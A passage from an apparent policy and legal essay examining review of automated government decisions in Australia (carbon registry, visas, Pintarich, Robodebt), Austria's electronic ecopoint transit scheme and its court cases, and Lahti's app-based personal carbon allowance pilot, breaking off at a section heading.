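The next step depends on who refused the correction. Usually it will have been a delegate, an official to whom the regulator has passed its powers. In that case, the steelworks has 28 days to ask the regulator to reconsider, and the regulator has 90 days to answer. If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the refusal is treated as confirmed. If the steelworks learned of the refusal on 1 March and objected on the last day, 29 March, it might have to wait until 27 June before it could go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal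 carries out merits review, so it can order the correction itself.

An automated refusal would follow a shorter path. Under section 87, the decision would be the regulator's rather than a delegate's, and applicants must seek reconsideration before going to the tribunal only if a delegate made the decision. On this reading, the steelworks could go straight to the tribunal and save almost four months. But the first person to examine the refusal might then be a tribunal member, even though an official could have fixed an obvious mistake in minutes.

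The steelworks could also ask the Federal Court to rectify the register under section 22. It would be challenging the entry itself, so this route does not depend on anyone having made a decision. The court may settle any question it needs to, and the regulator must carry out the order. But the order cannot take effect before the day the court makes it, so the court cannot backdate credits the steelworks needed for a deadline that has passed.

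Compensation is harder to obtain. Section 91 protects the minister, the department's secretary, the regulator and their delegates from damages claims over anything they did, or failed to do, in good faith under the Act. A program has no intentions, so a court would presumably ask whether the officials responsible for it had acted in good faith. The section does not protect the Commonwealth or Trovio, the company that helps the regulator run the platform, but the steelworks would still need a legal basis for suing them. Section 94 requires the Commonwealth to pay reasonable compensation if the Act's operation would otherwise take someone's property on unjust terms, a narrower ground than a loss caused by a mistake.

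If an employee had deliberately put the credits in the wrong account, they would face up to seven years in prison under section 23. The prosecution would have to prove that the employee knew the entry was false, so the offence would not cover a programmer's honest error.

### Visa decisions and the malfunction clause

Parliament created a similar power for visas in 2001, when it added sections 495A and 495B to the Migration Act 1958. Section 495A lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Act's visa provisions, and those decisions count as the minister's. The arrangement does not have to be a legislative instrument, so Parliament has less chance to object than under the registry Act.

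Under section 495B, if the program was not functioning correctly, the minister may replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant, provided the same visa rules would have allowed it. For example, if a bug caused the program to misread a student's date of birth and refuse the application, the minister could grant the visa without waiting for an appeal. The minister could not use the section to withdraw a visa that the program had granted by mistake.

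The minister has no duty to consider using the remedy, even if the applicant asks. The remedy is also unavailable when the program worked as its designers intended but relied on an outdated police record or an unlawful criterion. In those cases the applicant must use the ordinary routes of review. The registry's correction power applies to a wrong entry even if the software that made it worked perfectly.

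Substitution can also complicate an appeal. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) asks agencies to consider whether a substituted decision will itself be open to merits review. This would matter to an applicant whose visa refusal is replaced by a visa with unwelcome conditions.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court considered what happens without an attribution clause. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 if he paid by the end of January. According to the letter, this figure included an estimate of the interest. He borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed interest.

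A tax official had typed details into a program that generated the letter from a template, and the official did not see the text before it went out. Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the remaining interest, and that the tax office could not simply take that decision back.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter looked like a decision, but the official had not reached any conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. The majority thought the facts were unusual and did not expect such cases to arise often.

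The third judge, Kerr, who has also stressed the value of merits review, pointed out that agencies already made many decisions by computer, some without any human thought. He said the legal idea of a decision had to keep up. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an official could disown an apparent decision by saying he had meant something else. In his view, a mistake might be a reason to correct a decision, but it did not mean that no decision had been made.

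Kerr's concern about reliance seems well founded. Pintarich could not have known how the tax office produced its letters, and he had taken out a loan because of one. The majority had reason for caution, since if every computer-generated letter were binding, a typing error could cancel a large debt. But a court could allow the authority to correct genuine mistakes, with some protection for people who had acted on them.

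Under the majority's test, a decision requires a mental process, so a fully automated refusal may not be a decision, and the applicant may have nothing to appeal. An attribution clause avoids this by making the program's output somebody's decision in law. Such a clause may not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office had used the program to write a letter, not to decide whether he owed interest.

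### Robodebt: authority to use a program is not enough

Robodebt was a government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year, although the law based benefits on what the person earned in each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing, averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden income while unemployed.

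A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong investigative powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that averaging did not comply with the income rules in social security law, according to *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees public access to government information.

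Social security law had contained an attribution clause since 2001, but a power to use computers does not make an unlawful calculation lawful. A malfunction clause like the one for visas would not have helped either, because the program worked as the government intended. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

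Some people had already successfully challenged their debts in the tribunal. The department did not appeal against those rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else. A tribunal that replaces decisions one at a time cannot force an agency to change the rule it used to make thousands of others.

### Three years of proposals

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine (Recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems (Recommendation 17.2).

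The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024), the consultation paper, identified 46 instances of legislation authorising automated decisions. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades, so some had safeguards and others had none. The department said the provisions would remain in operation while it developed the framework.

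The public has no easy way to tell whether or how agencies use these powers. In a review of agency websites in October 2025, the OAIC identified 64 statutes with such provisions, covering 23 agencies. Only four agencies disclosed in the information they must publish that they used automated decision-making, and they did not explain clearly how. Another nine referred to it without confirming that they used it, and none had published a policy on it. The OAIC acknowledged that an agency with the power to automate may not be using it, as seems to be the case with section 87. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Clean Energy Regulator was among the agencies reviewed.

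In March 2026 the OPC issued guidance for agencies that want new legislation. Under this guidance, a person identified by position or title should have ultimate responsibility for an automated decision, although an entity with its own legal personality is also acceptable. Agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before proposing to automate a discretion or a value judgement. The OPC warns that Senate committees will check whether a system might apply fixed criteria to decisions that require attention to the individual case.

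The government was nevertheless seeking to automate such decisions in disability insurance. Its bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The bill thus addresses the question that section 87 leaves open, but by extending automation to the decisions where human consideration matters most. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said that the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and that automated decisions would become harder to review.

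Aged care shows what can happen when staff cannot intervene. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use a tool that sets older people's level of support from data collected by human assessors, who could not override the result. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and received less support. A Senate inquiry later heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The number of requests suggests that the tool had shifted work from assessors to reviewers, although it does not show how many results were wrong.

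The Senate passed a bill to ensure that professional judgement took priority. By September the government had conceded a narrower fix. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it applies only to "clearly incorrect" results. That may exclude borderline cases, where an experienced assessor's judgement would be most useful.

In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement added little to the consultation paper, which had given the department the same task 20 months earlier.

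Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decision-making, give people a right to a fast review, and ensure a human oversees high-risk decisions and can override them. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the bill is meant to implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. Organisations representing older and disabled people have called for similar safeguards. The governing Labor Party has a majority in the lower house, so the bill cannot pass there without its support.

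In September 2026 Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions. The next scheduled change is a disclosure duty under privacy law, due to start on 10 December 2026. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies any use of software to make, or strongly influence, decisions that significantly affect people. The duty should help visa and welfare applicants more than the companies that hold most emissions units, and it gives no one a new right of appeal.

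### Does it help to name a decision-maker?

A program cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense, but an attribution clause makes somebody answerable for it. The clause also gives the affected person a decision to challenge, when under the majority's reasoning in Pintarich there might otherwise be none, and makes it harder for an agency to disown a result it regrets.

One objection is that the named decision-maker never considered the matter. If a program refuses a visa, a minister who has not heard of the applicant can explain the refusal only by describing how the program works. Ministers have long answered for decisions they never saw, which officials make in their name, but in those cases an official has read the file and can give reasons.

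This is a minor problem when the law leaves no discretion. If an owner gives a valid instruction to transfer 500 units, the regulator must carry it out, so having an official consider it would not improve the result. The regulator can properly answer for the rule, the testing of the code and the correction of faults.

The objection is much stronger when the law grants a discretion, because the applicant is then entitled to genuine consideration of her circumstances. Declaring in a clause that the minister made the decision does not provide that consideration. The disability bill would make this lack of consideration a general feature of the scheme. Later review by a person would be a poor substitute for many applicants, who may be too ill or discouraged to appeal.

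An attribution clause therefore needs to come with a power to change the result. EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but an Australian attribution clause does not create such a right by itself. The registry Act does provide a broad power of correction and access to a tribunal. The Migration Act's malfunction clause offers much less, since the minister can ignore a request to use it. In aged care, the people who had met the applicant and could see the result was wrong had no power to change it.

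## Austria's ecopoints: emission-based transit permits debited electronically

From 1993 into the mid-2000s, a lorry crossing Austria between two other countries had to use up ecopoints for the journey. Each point stood for a small amount of engine pollution, so it was both an emission allowance and a travel permit. Unlike the units in Australia's registry, ecopoints came from a fixed annual total.

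Austria lies on a main route between northern and southern Europe, and much of the traffic runs through narrow Alpine valleys. In 1992 it agreed with the European Economic Community to cut nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from transit lorries by 60% by the end of 2003. When Austria joined the EU in 1995, the agreement's rules became Protocol No 9 to its accession treaty. Such a protocol has the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties, so ministers cannot change it by ordinary regulation.

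### The price of a crossing

The annual total came from one multiplication:

ecopoints for the year = transit journeys in 1991 × NOx target for the year

Lorries made 1,490,900 transit journeys through Austria in 1991, according to the European Court of Justice in *Republic of Austria v Council of the European Union* (2001), an interim order in a dispute over the scheme. The scheme initially assumed that each lorry emitted 15.8 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour of engine work. Multiplying the two figures gives 23,556,220 points. The European Commission then set a lower total for each year in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 3298/94* (1994).

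Each crossing required as many points as the lorry's certified emission value in grams per kilowatt-hour. *Regulation (EC) No 2327/2003* (2003), a later act that extended the scheme, gives the rounding rule, under which 7.5 becomes 8 and 7.4 becomes 7. If the haulier had only a type-approval certificate, which covers a model of engine, officials added 10% to the value on it.

A lorry from 1988 was treated as emitting 15.8 g/kWh because it predated October 1990, so it used 16 points per crossing. A 1998 lorry with a type-approval value of 7.0 g/kWh was assigned 7.7 and used 8 points. If its driver could not produce a certificate, the default of 15.8 applied and the crossing used 16 points. The table shows how many crossings each year's total points would have allowed if all lorries had been like the first example, or all like the second.

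| Year | Target (g/kWh) | Total points | Crossings at 16 points | Crossings at 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 11.33 | 16,889,810 | 1,056,000 | 2,111,000 |
| 2000 | 7.87 | 11,730,998 | 733,000 | 1,466,000 |
| 2003 | 6.32 | 9,422,488 | 589,000 | 1,178,000 |

A given lorry needed the same number of ecopoints for every crossing, regardless of distance or load. Shorter crossings produced less gas, so a point, unlike a carbon allowance, did not represent a fixed weight of emissions. Some journeys needed no points, including those carrying post, works of art for exhibition, or bees.

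### Shares for states and hauliers

The Commission gave 96.66% of the points to member states on a fixed scale. Italy received 34% of these, Germany 32%, Austria 14% and the Netherlands 8%. Portugal's share for 1997 was about 3,600 points, enough for 450 crossings by the newer lorry. The other 3.34% went into a reserve, along with any points that states returned in October because they did not expect to use them.

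Italy, Greece and Germany had priority for part of the reserve. To allocate most of the rest, the Commission multiplied the points a state was likely to need by the proportion it had used the year before, and then by its lorries' average emissions relative to the year's target. The last factor favoured states with dirtier fleets, even though the scheme was meant to reward clean lorries.

Each state then divided its share among its own hauliers. The regulation gave no criteria for this step, so two states could treat firms with identical lorries differently. The national shares also weakened the incentive to buy cleaner vehicles. *The Transit Agreement in Practice*, an analysis from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found that Greek, British and Irish carriers seemed to have enough points to keep using obsolete lorries.

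### From paper cards to the ecotag

At first, drivers stuck printed points onto a card, cancelled them by signing or stamping across the edge, and handed the card to officials. The Protocol allowed border checks of this kind only until the end of 1996. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1524/96* (1996) therefore introduced the ecotag, an electronic device fixed behind the windscreen. The electronic system started in April 1998, according to a European Parliament report (2001). From that year, states could use paper for no more than 0.6% of the points.

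The tag held an identification number, the lorry's country of registration and its NOx value. Austrian roadside equipment read it by microwave as the lorry passed, at up to 120 km/h, and deducted the points from the total of the country of registration. The deduction followed fixed rules, so no official had to consider an ordinary crossing. Austria then had 48 hours to send the details to the country of registration.

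The ecotag did not detect where a lorry was going; it relied on the driver's declaration. The scheme covered only transit, so a driver delivering to Innsbruck needed no ecopoints, but she had to set the tag to "non-transit" before the border and carry papers to prove that her journey was not transit. If she forgot to set the tag, the system treated her journey as transit. Under the Commission's specification, only the setting on entry counted. The Finnish city of Lahti later used phones to detect trips automatically.

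### Failed tags, empty accounts and objections

Austrian officials could take "appropriate measures", within the limits of proportionality, if someone had tampered with a tag, the driver lacked papers for a non-transit journey, the tag held too few points, or the lorry's home country had used up its allocation. A haulier could therefore face these measures because of other firms' journeys. The regulation did not define the measures and left prosecution to national law, with further sanctions under EU haulage rules for repeat offenders.

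The tag also had to record the state of its battery, its latest communication and any interference. An official could use these data to tell a flat battery from fraud, but the regulation did not say what should happen to a driver whose tag had failed. A haulier who had a paper card might have been able to use it instead.

The regulation also gave hauliers no procedure for objecting. A driver fined in Austria would have had to challenge the fine under Austrian law, and a firm that wanted more points would have had to ask its own government. A wrong debit was more awkward to challenge, because Austria ran the equipment but the points came out of another country's total. The regulation mentioned returning points only for the empty leg of an exempt journey.

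In November 2003 the Court held that Austria, as manager of the system, had to correct errors caused by wrongly set tags (press release, *Austria's action challenging the distribution of ecopoints for 2001 is dismissed*, 2003). A haulier could have relied on this principle to dispute a debit, but the case concerned national statistics, and the original scheme had only six weeks left to run.

### The 108 per cent clause

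As lorries became cleaner, more of them could cross on the same number of points. The environmental news site edie, in *Austria cuts exhaust emissions by 56 in nine years*, describes the clause that was supposed to prevent this. If journeys in any year exceeded the 1991 figure by more than 8%, which meant passing 1,610,172, the Commission had to recalculate the following year's total:

next year's ecopoints = forecast average NOx value × 0.0658 × 23,556,220

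Multiplying the last two numbers shows that the formula provided enough points for about 1.55 million crossings by lorries as clean as forecast, about 4% more crossings than in 1991.

Austria counted 1,706,436 journeys in 1999, about 14.5% above the 1991 level. The Commission calculated that the points total for 2000 had to fall by 2,184,552, nearly a fifth. Much of the year had already passed, and the Commission warned that a cut this large would leave practically no points for the last quarter. It proposed to make 30% of the cut in each of 2000, 2001 and 2002, and the last 10% in 2003.

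During the negotiations, the Commission discovered that the lorries with an emission value of zero in Austria's statistics had crossed illegally without using any points. It had previously taken them for vehicles that caused no pollution. Suppose nine lorries use 7 points each and a tenth lorry uses none. The average is 7 if the tenth lorry is left out and 6.3 if it counts as zero, and under the formula that difference amounts to 1,085,000 points. Once the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, left out the zeros, the cut shrank to 1,009,501 points.

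Austria argued that the zeros should stay in the calculation, because leaving them out let illegal traffic weaken the protection promised in the Protocol. Austria wanted fewer lorries, and its method had that effect, but it treated the offenders as if their engines were clean. The headnotes to the final judgment, *Republic of Austria v Council of the European Union* (2003), list a calculation based on the average use of ecopoints as impermissible, which appears to mean that the Council was right to exclude the zeros.

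### Austria v Council

Austria voted against the regulation that spread the cut over four years, and in December 2000 asked the Court to annul it. The Council and the Commission replied that free movement of goods required a gradual reduction, and that the scheme was about pollution, which was already falling.

In February 2001 the Court's President ruled on interim measures. He noted that the number of journeys triggered the clause, regardless of the lorries' emissions, so the clause appeared to treat growing traffic as a harm in itself. He suspended a provision that would have spread all future cuts over several years. But he left the staggered cut for 1999 in place, because the lorries that should have been kept out in 2000 had already crossed.

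The Court gave its final ruling on 11 September 2003. According to its press release, *The Ecopoints Regulation 2000 is to remain in force* (2003), the Council could not use an ordinary regulation to introduce a general rule of staggering reductions that contradicted the Protocol. The four-year schedule for the 1999 excess was also unlawful. However, Austria had not supplied definitive statistics until September 2000, and applying the whole cut in the remaining three months would have stopped almost all road transit. The Council could therefore have spread the reduction over the rest of 2000 and all of 2001, but not beyond.

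The judges annulled the schedule but declared its effects definitive for the sake of legal certainty. As in Borealis, the challenger proved that the total was wrong, but it remained in force. Even less could be corrected here, because the ruling came less than four months before the original scheme ended. A decision in 2001 could have reduced the traffic, but by late 2003 the Court could only have punished hauliers for journeys that others had made four years earlier.

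### Journeys with no recorded exit

The statistics for 2000 caused a second dispute. According to Agence Europe's *Commission decides not to reduce ecopoints* (2001), Austria reported 1,696,794 transit journeys, again well above the threshold. Other governments doubted that all of these journeys had taken place and contested 147,202 of them: 92,816 had no data on departure, and in 54,386 cases the lorry had entered and left at the same border point. Without the disputed journeys, the total was 1,549,592, below the threshold, and in July 2001 the Commission refused to cut the number of ecopoints.

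Austria sued again, relying on what it called the declaration principle, under which a journey counted as transit if the lorry's tag recorded it as transit on entry. The Court rejected this argument in November 2003. A transit journey starts and ends outside Austria, so Austria had to prove that each lorry had left as well as entered. It had offered no such evidence for the disputed journeys.

The ruling makes sense for a lorry that turned round and went home. It is less satisfying for the 92,816 journeys without departure data, because a missing record may mean only that the equipment failed to read the tag. Austria also had some reason to complain, since the Commission had instructed it in the specification to go by the setting on entry. But Austria operated the readers and was the only party that could have improved the records. The Commission refused a cut for 2002 on similar grounds,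 according to Agence Europe's *Commission decides not to reduce ecopoints for 2002*. The doubtful entries in that case included lorries that had continued by train.

### Cleaner lorries, more traffic

In December 2000 the Commission reported that NOx emissions had fallen by 55.7%, close to the 60% target. The European Parliament's environment committee objected that the reported fall was an average per lorry. It pointed out that transit journeys had risen by 52% between 1993 and 2000, from 1,116,566 to 1,696,754.

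Both sides chose figures that suited them. Traffic was unusually low in 1993, and journeys in 2000 were only 14% above their level in 1991, the scheme's base year. Certified emissions per lorry fell by 55.7%, from 15.8 to 7.0 g/kWh. Allowing for the growth in journeys, total emissions in 2000 were about half their 1991 level on certified values. That is a large improvement, though hauliers would probably have replaced many of their old lorries anyway.

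Certified values are also a poor guide to air quality in a particular valley. The committee reported that NOx from transit lorries on the main route, through the Inn Valley and over the Brenner Pass, rose by 16% between 1993 and 2000. A measuring station beside the motorway at Vomp recorded nitrogen dioxide levels continuously above the EU limit. The Council correctly replied that most vehicles on Austrian roads were outside the ecopoint system, but this did not reduce the pollution for people living beside the motorway.

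The Protocol expired at the end of 2003, and the EU replaced it with a weaker scheme while it negotiated new rules on road charges. Lorries rated at five points or less could now cross freely, even every day. Those rated at six to eight still needed points, and dirtier ones were banned, apart from Greek lorries and some specialised vehicles. The 1988 lorry in the earlier example would have been banned. The regulation stated that it did not directly limit the number of transits.

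Austria voted against this scheme as well and challenged it in court, arguing that it failed to control lorry numbers and was an inadequate way to reduce emissions. Commercial Motor's *Euro court supports ecopoints* reported that the Court had rejected the argument and found the system not "manifestly deficient". The magazine gave no case number and may have been describing an advocate general's opinion instead of a judgment. Hauliers disliked the scheme for the opposite reason. Britain's Freight Transport Association had called ecopoints unfair and a restriction on free movement, according to Commercial Motor's *Ecopoints threat*.

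The regulation ruled out any points system after 2006. The Austrian state of Tyrol has since turned to direct restrictions on lorries, including a "dosing" system that limits how many may enter at busy times. Italy is challenging four of these measures before the Court. An advocate general has proposed rejecting the complaint about dosing, trans.info reports.

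## Lahti's personal carbon allowances for daily travel

Personal carbon allowances would ration individuals' emissions, much as ecopoints rationed pollution from lorries. In the usual proposal, a government gives every adult an equal budget of greenhouse gas emissions, reduces it over time and lets people trade. Someone who rarely drives could sell part of her budget to a neighbour with a long commute. Other versions give larger budgets to people with greater needs. In 2020 the Finnish city of Lahti tried a voluntary scheme of this kind for daily travel, using a phone app to detect how people moved around.

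### The British assessment of 2008

The idea of personal carbon allowances dates from the 1990s. The original design covered transport fuel, home heating and electricity, which together produce around 40% of energy-related emissions in rich countries. Each person would have had a carbon account and a card, and paying for petrol or electricity would have reduced their balance.

David Miliband, then the UK's environment secretary, took up the proposal in 2006, and his department, Defra, commissioned research on it. *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), a set of slides from the British Institute of Energy Economics, put the cost of the scheme at £700 million to £2 billion to set up and another £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run. It put the benefit of making people more aware of their emissions at no more than £343 million in 2013, about a third of the lowest estimate of the annual running costs.

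Many members of the public also disliked the idea. They thought it would be inconvenient and complicated and doubted that it would achieve much, according to edie's *Defra personal carbon trading ahead of its time*. In May 2008 Defra (2008) announced that it would stop its research, though it might return to the idea if the costs or the value of the carbon savings changed. The main problem with the technology was its price. Defra saw no insurmountable technical obstacles, according to TABLE's *Personal carbon trading report published by Defra*.

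The research also estimated that, under equal budgets, about 71% of low-income households would have had allowances left over to sell, while 55% of high-income households would have had to buy more. A small group of poor households, most of them in the countryside, would have lost out. MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee regretted the government's decision to stop. Their *Select Committee on Environmental Audit Fifth Report* argued that any policy to cut household emissions would expose existing inequalities, and that the government should compensate people where appropriate.

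### The case for AI

In 2021 four climate and energy researchers argued that artificial intelligence and the experience of the pandemic had made personal allowances more workable than they had been in 2008.

The researchers expected AI to do most of the bookkeeping. Machine-learning programs would collect data on a person's emissions and fill the gaps with estimates based on stops at petrol stations, check-ins at venues and past journeys. An app would work out the mode of transport from the user's speed and route, and estimate food emissions from the user's purchases. AI would also give people personal advice and learn which advice changed their behaviour. They did not propose that AI should choose the cap or decide hardship claims. Others have since simulated markets in which a learning system sets the allowances.

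Automating the records would probably make the scheme cheaper, but would make the records harder to dispute. A petrol receipt shows how many litres a driver bought, whereas a program that detects only a stop at a petrol station has to estimate the amount, and could count fuel for a driver who bought only coffee.

The four researchers also thought that people who had accepted tracking to contain COVID-19 might accept it to protect the climate. But they acknowledged that distrust had kept many Europeans and Americans from using contact-tracing apps, and that a review had found that only 16 of 50 such apps explicitly promised to anonymise and secure users' data. They therefore recommended trials in technologically advanced countries where people care about the climate. Lahti had just finished such a trial.

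### From the city's cap to a personal budget

Lahti, a Finnish city of about 120,000 people, ran its pilot as part of CitiCAP, an EU-funded project that also built a cycle path. According to the City of Lahti's *Personal carbon trading*, the city based the total allowance on its emission targets and adjusted it for the number of participants. New participants therefore did not reduce anyone else's allowance.

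To find a baseline, the project recorded the journeys of about 150 residents. The average resident emitted 21 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a week through travel. The city set the basic budget 20% below this, at 17 kg, and planned to lower it gradually to 25% below the baseline, or just under 16 kg.

Residents helped decide who should get a larger carbon budget. The project team interviewed 60 people, according to *Lahti*, an account of the pilot by the French research group Mobile Lives Forum. They rejected both identical budgets and a smaller percentage cut for people who lived far from the centre. They wanted everyone to make the same percentage cut, but with a budget up to 30% larger for people with children, a serious health problem or long distances to work and services. The largest budget was thus about 22 kg a week. The City of Lahti's *PCT pilot in the CitiCAP-project* gives the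 average as 19 kg.

The project then put the criteria to 304 respondents. Mobile Lives Forum calls this a vote, but *Needs must?* (von Wright, Kaseva and Kahiluoto, 2022) describes it as a survey of what people considered fair. A survey of this size can guide a voluntary trial, but an elected body would have to adopt the criteria for a compulsory scheme.

About 20% of participants received a larger budget because they lived more than 10 km from their work, the centre or essential services, and 3% because of their health. Users described their circumstances in a questionnaire when they joined. The city collected no personal information, so it had little chance of checking users' answers, such as how many children they had.

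### How the app counted trips and set a price

The app used a phone's GPS and accelerometer (motion sensor) to distinguish walking, cycling, cars, buses, trams, trains and the metro. It multiplied the distance travelled by an emission factor for each mode of travel. One company supplied the detection technology, a second calculated emissions and rewards, and a third built the app. The city ran the project, so it was the obvious body to hold responsible for mistakes by any of the three.

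In tests, the app usually identified more than 80% of activities correctly, according to the City of Lahti's *Motivating citizens to reduce their mobility emissions through personal carbon trading*. But about 40% of the activities were stationary. If the app got 80 out of 100 activities right, including all 40 stationary ones, it correctly identified only 40 of the 60 trips, or two in three.

Users who stayed within their budget over a four-week period earned virtual euros, which they could spend on bus tickets, swimming and discounts in local shops. The price of carbon determined how much they earned. From a base of €0.10 per kilogram, it rose when users as a group overspent and fell when they saved. The researchers also changed it deliberately to see how people would react, raising it to €0.50 for two weeks and €0.75 for one week, and trying a price of zero (Valjakka, 2021, *The effect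 of carbon allowance price on mobility emissions*).

Despite the scheme's name, the model had no market where participants could trade emissions with each other, according to Turner (2021) in *CitiCAP Journal 6*. Turner followed the pilot as an expert for the EU fund and had worked on Defra's assessment in 2008. Mobile Lives Forum reports that people who went over budget had to buy credits with their virtual euros, but the city says they paid nothing.

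A resident with the basic budget of 17 kg a week has 68 kg for the four weeks. The city's target of a 25% cut, about 5 kg a week, was equivalent to replacing 20 km of driving, according to The Jakarta Post's *Finnish town offers prizes to turn residents green* (2020). That implies about 0.26 kg per kilometre by car. If she drives 50 km a week and takes a few buses, she might emit 14 kg a week, or 56 kg in total. She would then save 12 kg and earn €1.20. At €0.75 per kilogram for the whole period, she would earn €9. If she emitted 80 kg instead, she would neither earn nor owe anything.

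### What the pilot achieved

The City of Lahti's *Personal carbon trading scheme made Lahti-people question their mobility choices* reports that people downloaded the app about 3,000 times and created about 2,500 accounts, almost twice the target of 1,300. But only 100 to 350 people used the app each week. Users were younger, richer and better educated than the average resident and less likely to own a car, so the pilot mostly did not reach the people with the most emissions to cut.

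During the three months of reliable data in autumn 2020, users' average emissions fell from 18 kg to 12 kg a week. In a control group of about 150 people, who had their travel recorded but took no part in the scheme, emissions fell from 17 kg to 14 kg. If users' emissions would have fallen by the same amount without the scheme, it could account for about half of their reduction. That estimate may be too high, because users could earn rewards by leaving their phones at home, an incentive the control group didn't have.

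The pandemic makes the figures harder to interpret. Travel in Lahti had already fallen by up to half in spring 2020, and infections rose again in the autumn. The City of Lahti concluded that COVID-19 was probably the main cause of the decline and that it could not isolate the scheme's effect.

The survey results are weak evidence too, since only 47 people answered the final questionnaire. About 17 of them (36%) said their travel had become more sustainable, about 43 (91%) considered the need-based budgets fair, and about 10 (21%) admitted cheating. Many people had left before the end, some of them tired of the app's repeated mistakes, and their answers might have been less favourable. Enthusiasm also seems to have been lower outside the project. In an earlier survey, 62% of 131 users were willing to take part in personal carbon trading, compared with 27% of 358 residents.

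Higher prices made no measurable difference to emissions. Only 37% of users noticed them, and those Valjakka interviewed said the weather and their schedules mattered more. The rewards were small. Users redeemed 175 vouchers worth about €2,400 in total, while the app cost around €1 million to develop. The respondents who had changed their habits said they did so mainly because of information about their own emissions and a wish to challenge themselves.

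A more recent plan also relies on financial rewards. *Optimizing a link-based travel incentive scheme integrating personal carbon trading* (2025) proposes paying car commuters to choose lower-carbon routes, partly with money from selling the resulting emission reductions. In the simulations, the incentive became less effective once commuters valued their time at more than $3.99 an hour, as most commuters in a country like Finland probably do.

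### The cost of a misread trip

If the app recorded a 5 km bicycle ride as a car journey, it would add about 1.3 kg to the user's account. She would lose 13 cents in rewards at the base price and 98 cents at the highest price. Nine such mistakes would cancel nearly all of the saving in the example above, but she would lose less than €1.20 at the base price.

She could also correct the mistake herself by changing the mode of transport in the app, without providing evidence or waiting for an official. This is the quickest remedy of any scheme described so far, but it was also one of the ways people cheated. Some respondents admitted changing a correctly recognised trip to earn more. Others had switched off GPS or left their phones at home.

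However, people can use this remedy only if they notice the mistake. Turner (2021), in *CitiCAP Zoom-in 3*, interviewed two residents whose records were probably wrong. One, who worked for the city, had installed the app only on her work phone, which she rarely carried at weekends. She saw little change in her balance and could not tell whether the cause was a bug, her short journeys or using the wrong phone. The other, a teacher with three children, sometimes opened the app before cycling but not before driving the family. Neither seems to have meant to deceive anyone, and the errors hardly mattered in a voluntary trial.

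### If the scheme were compulsory

In a compulsory scheme, the same errors could cost people money or, if the law also blocked travel after the budget ran out, prevent a journey. In *Possibilities for mobility-related personal carbon trading as a policy tool*, the City of Lahti expects that a compulsory scheme with penalties would probably reduce emissions and would make real trading possible. But it considers such a scheme difficult to run through a phone, because cheating is easy and the app still misreads trips.

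The authority running a compulsory scheme would first have to decide how to treat unrecorded trips. When Lahti received no data from a user, it filled the gap with average daily emissions to keep supply and demand in balance. That average was about 3 kg, while driving 100 km produces about 26 kg. If the authority charged users this average, anyone planning a long drive would gain by turning off their phone. A much higher default would remove this incentive, but it would also punish people whose battery had died. Austria set a high default for ecopoints, charging a lorry without a certificate at the highest rate.

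Users could no longer correct their own trips without proof, and the most climate-friendly journeys are the hardest to prove. A cyclist has no ticket to show, as a bus passenger might. If the authority demanded evidence for every correction, the app's estimate would usually stand. It might be fairer to accept plausible corrections and investigate only suspicious patterns, such as a commuter claiming to cycle 40 km in half an hour. Some people would still cheat, but the authority could limit this with spot checks.

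A formula alone would not be enough to decide hardship claims. Suppose a patient without a usable bus connection drives 60 km to hospital and back twice a week. These journeys alone produce about 31 kg a week, well above Lahti's maximum of 22 kg. An official would need the power to grant more than the maximum, and a tribunal would need the power to replace a refusal with its own decision. As with other finely divisible allowances, the overall cap would not justify denying such an appeal, since giving the patient another 9 kg a week would reduce the weekly allowance of each of 100,000 residents by less than a tenth of a gram.

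Delay would be a bigger problem. Australia's emissions regulator has 90 days to reconsider a disputed registry decision, which is longer than three of Lahti's four-week periods. The patient would need extra allowances immediately, and the authority could recover them later if the claim turned out to be false. Speed would be especially important if an empty account could stop a journey, as a red health code did in China during the pandemic.

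### Arguments about fairness and surveillance

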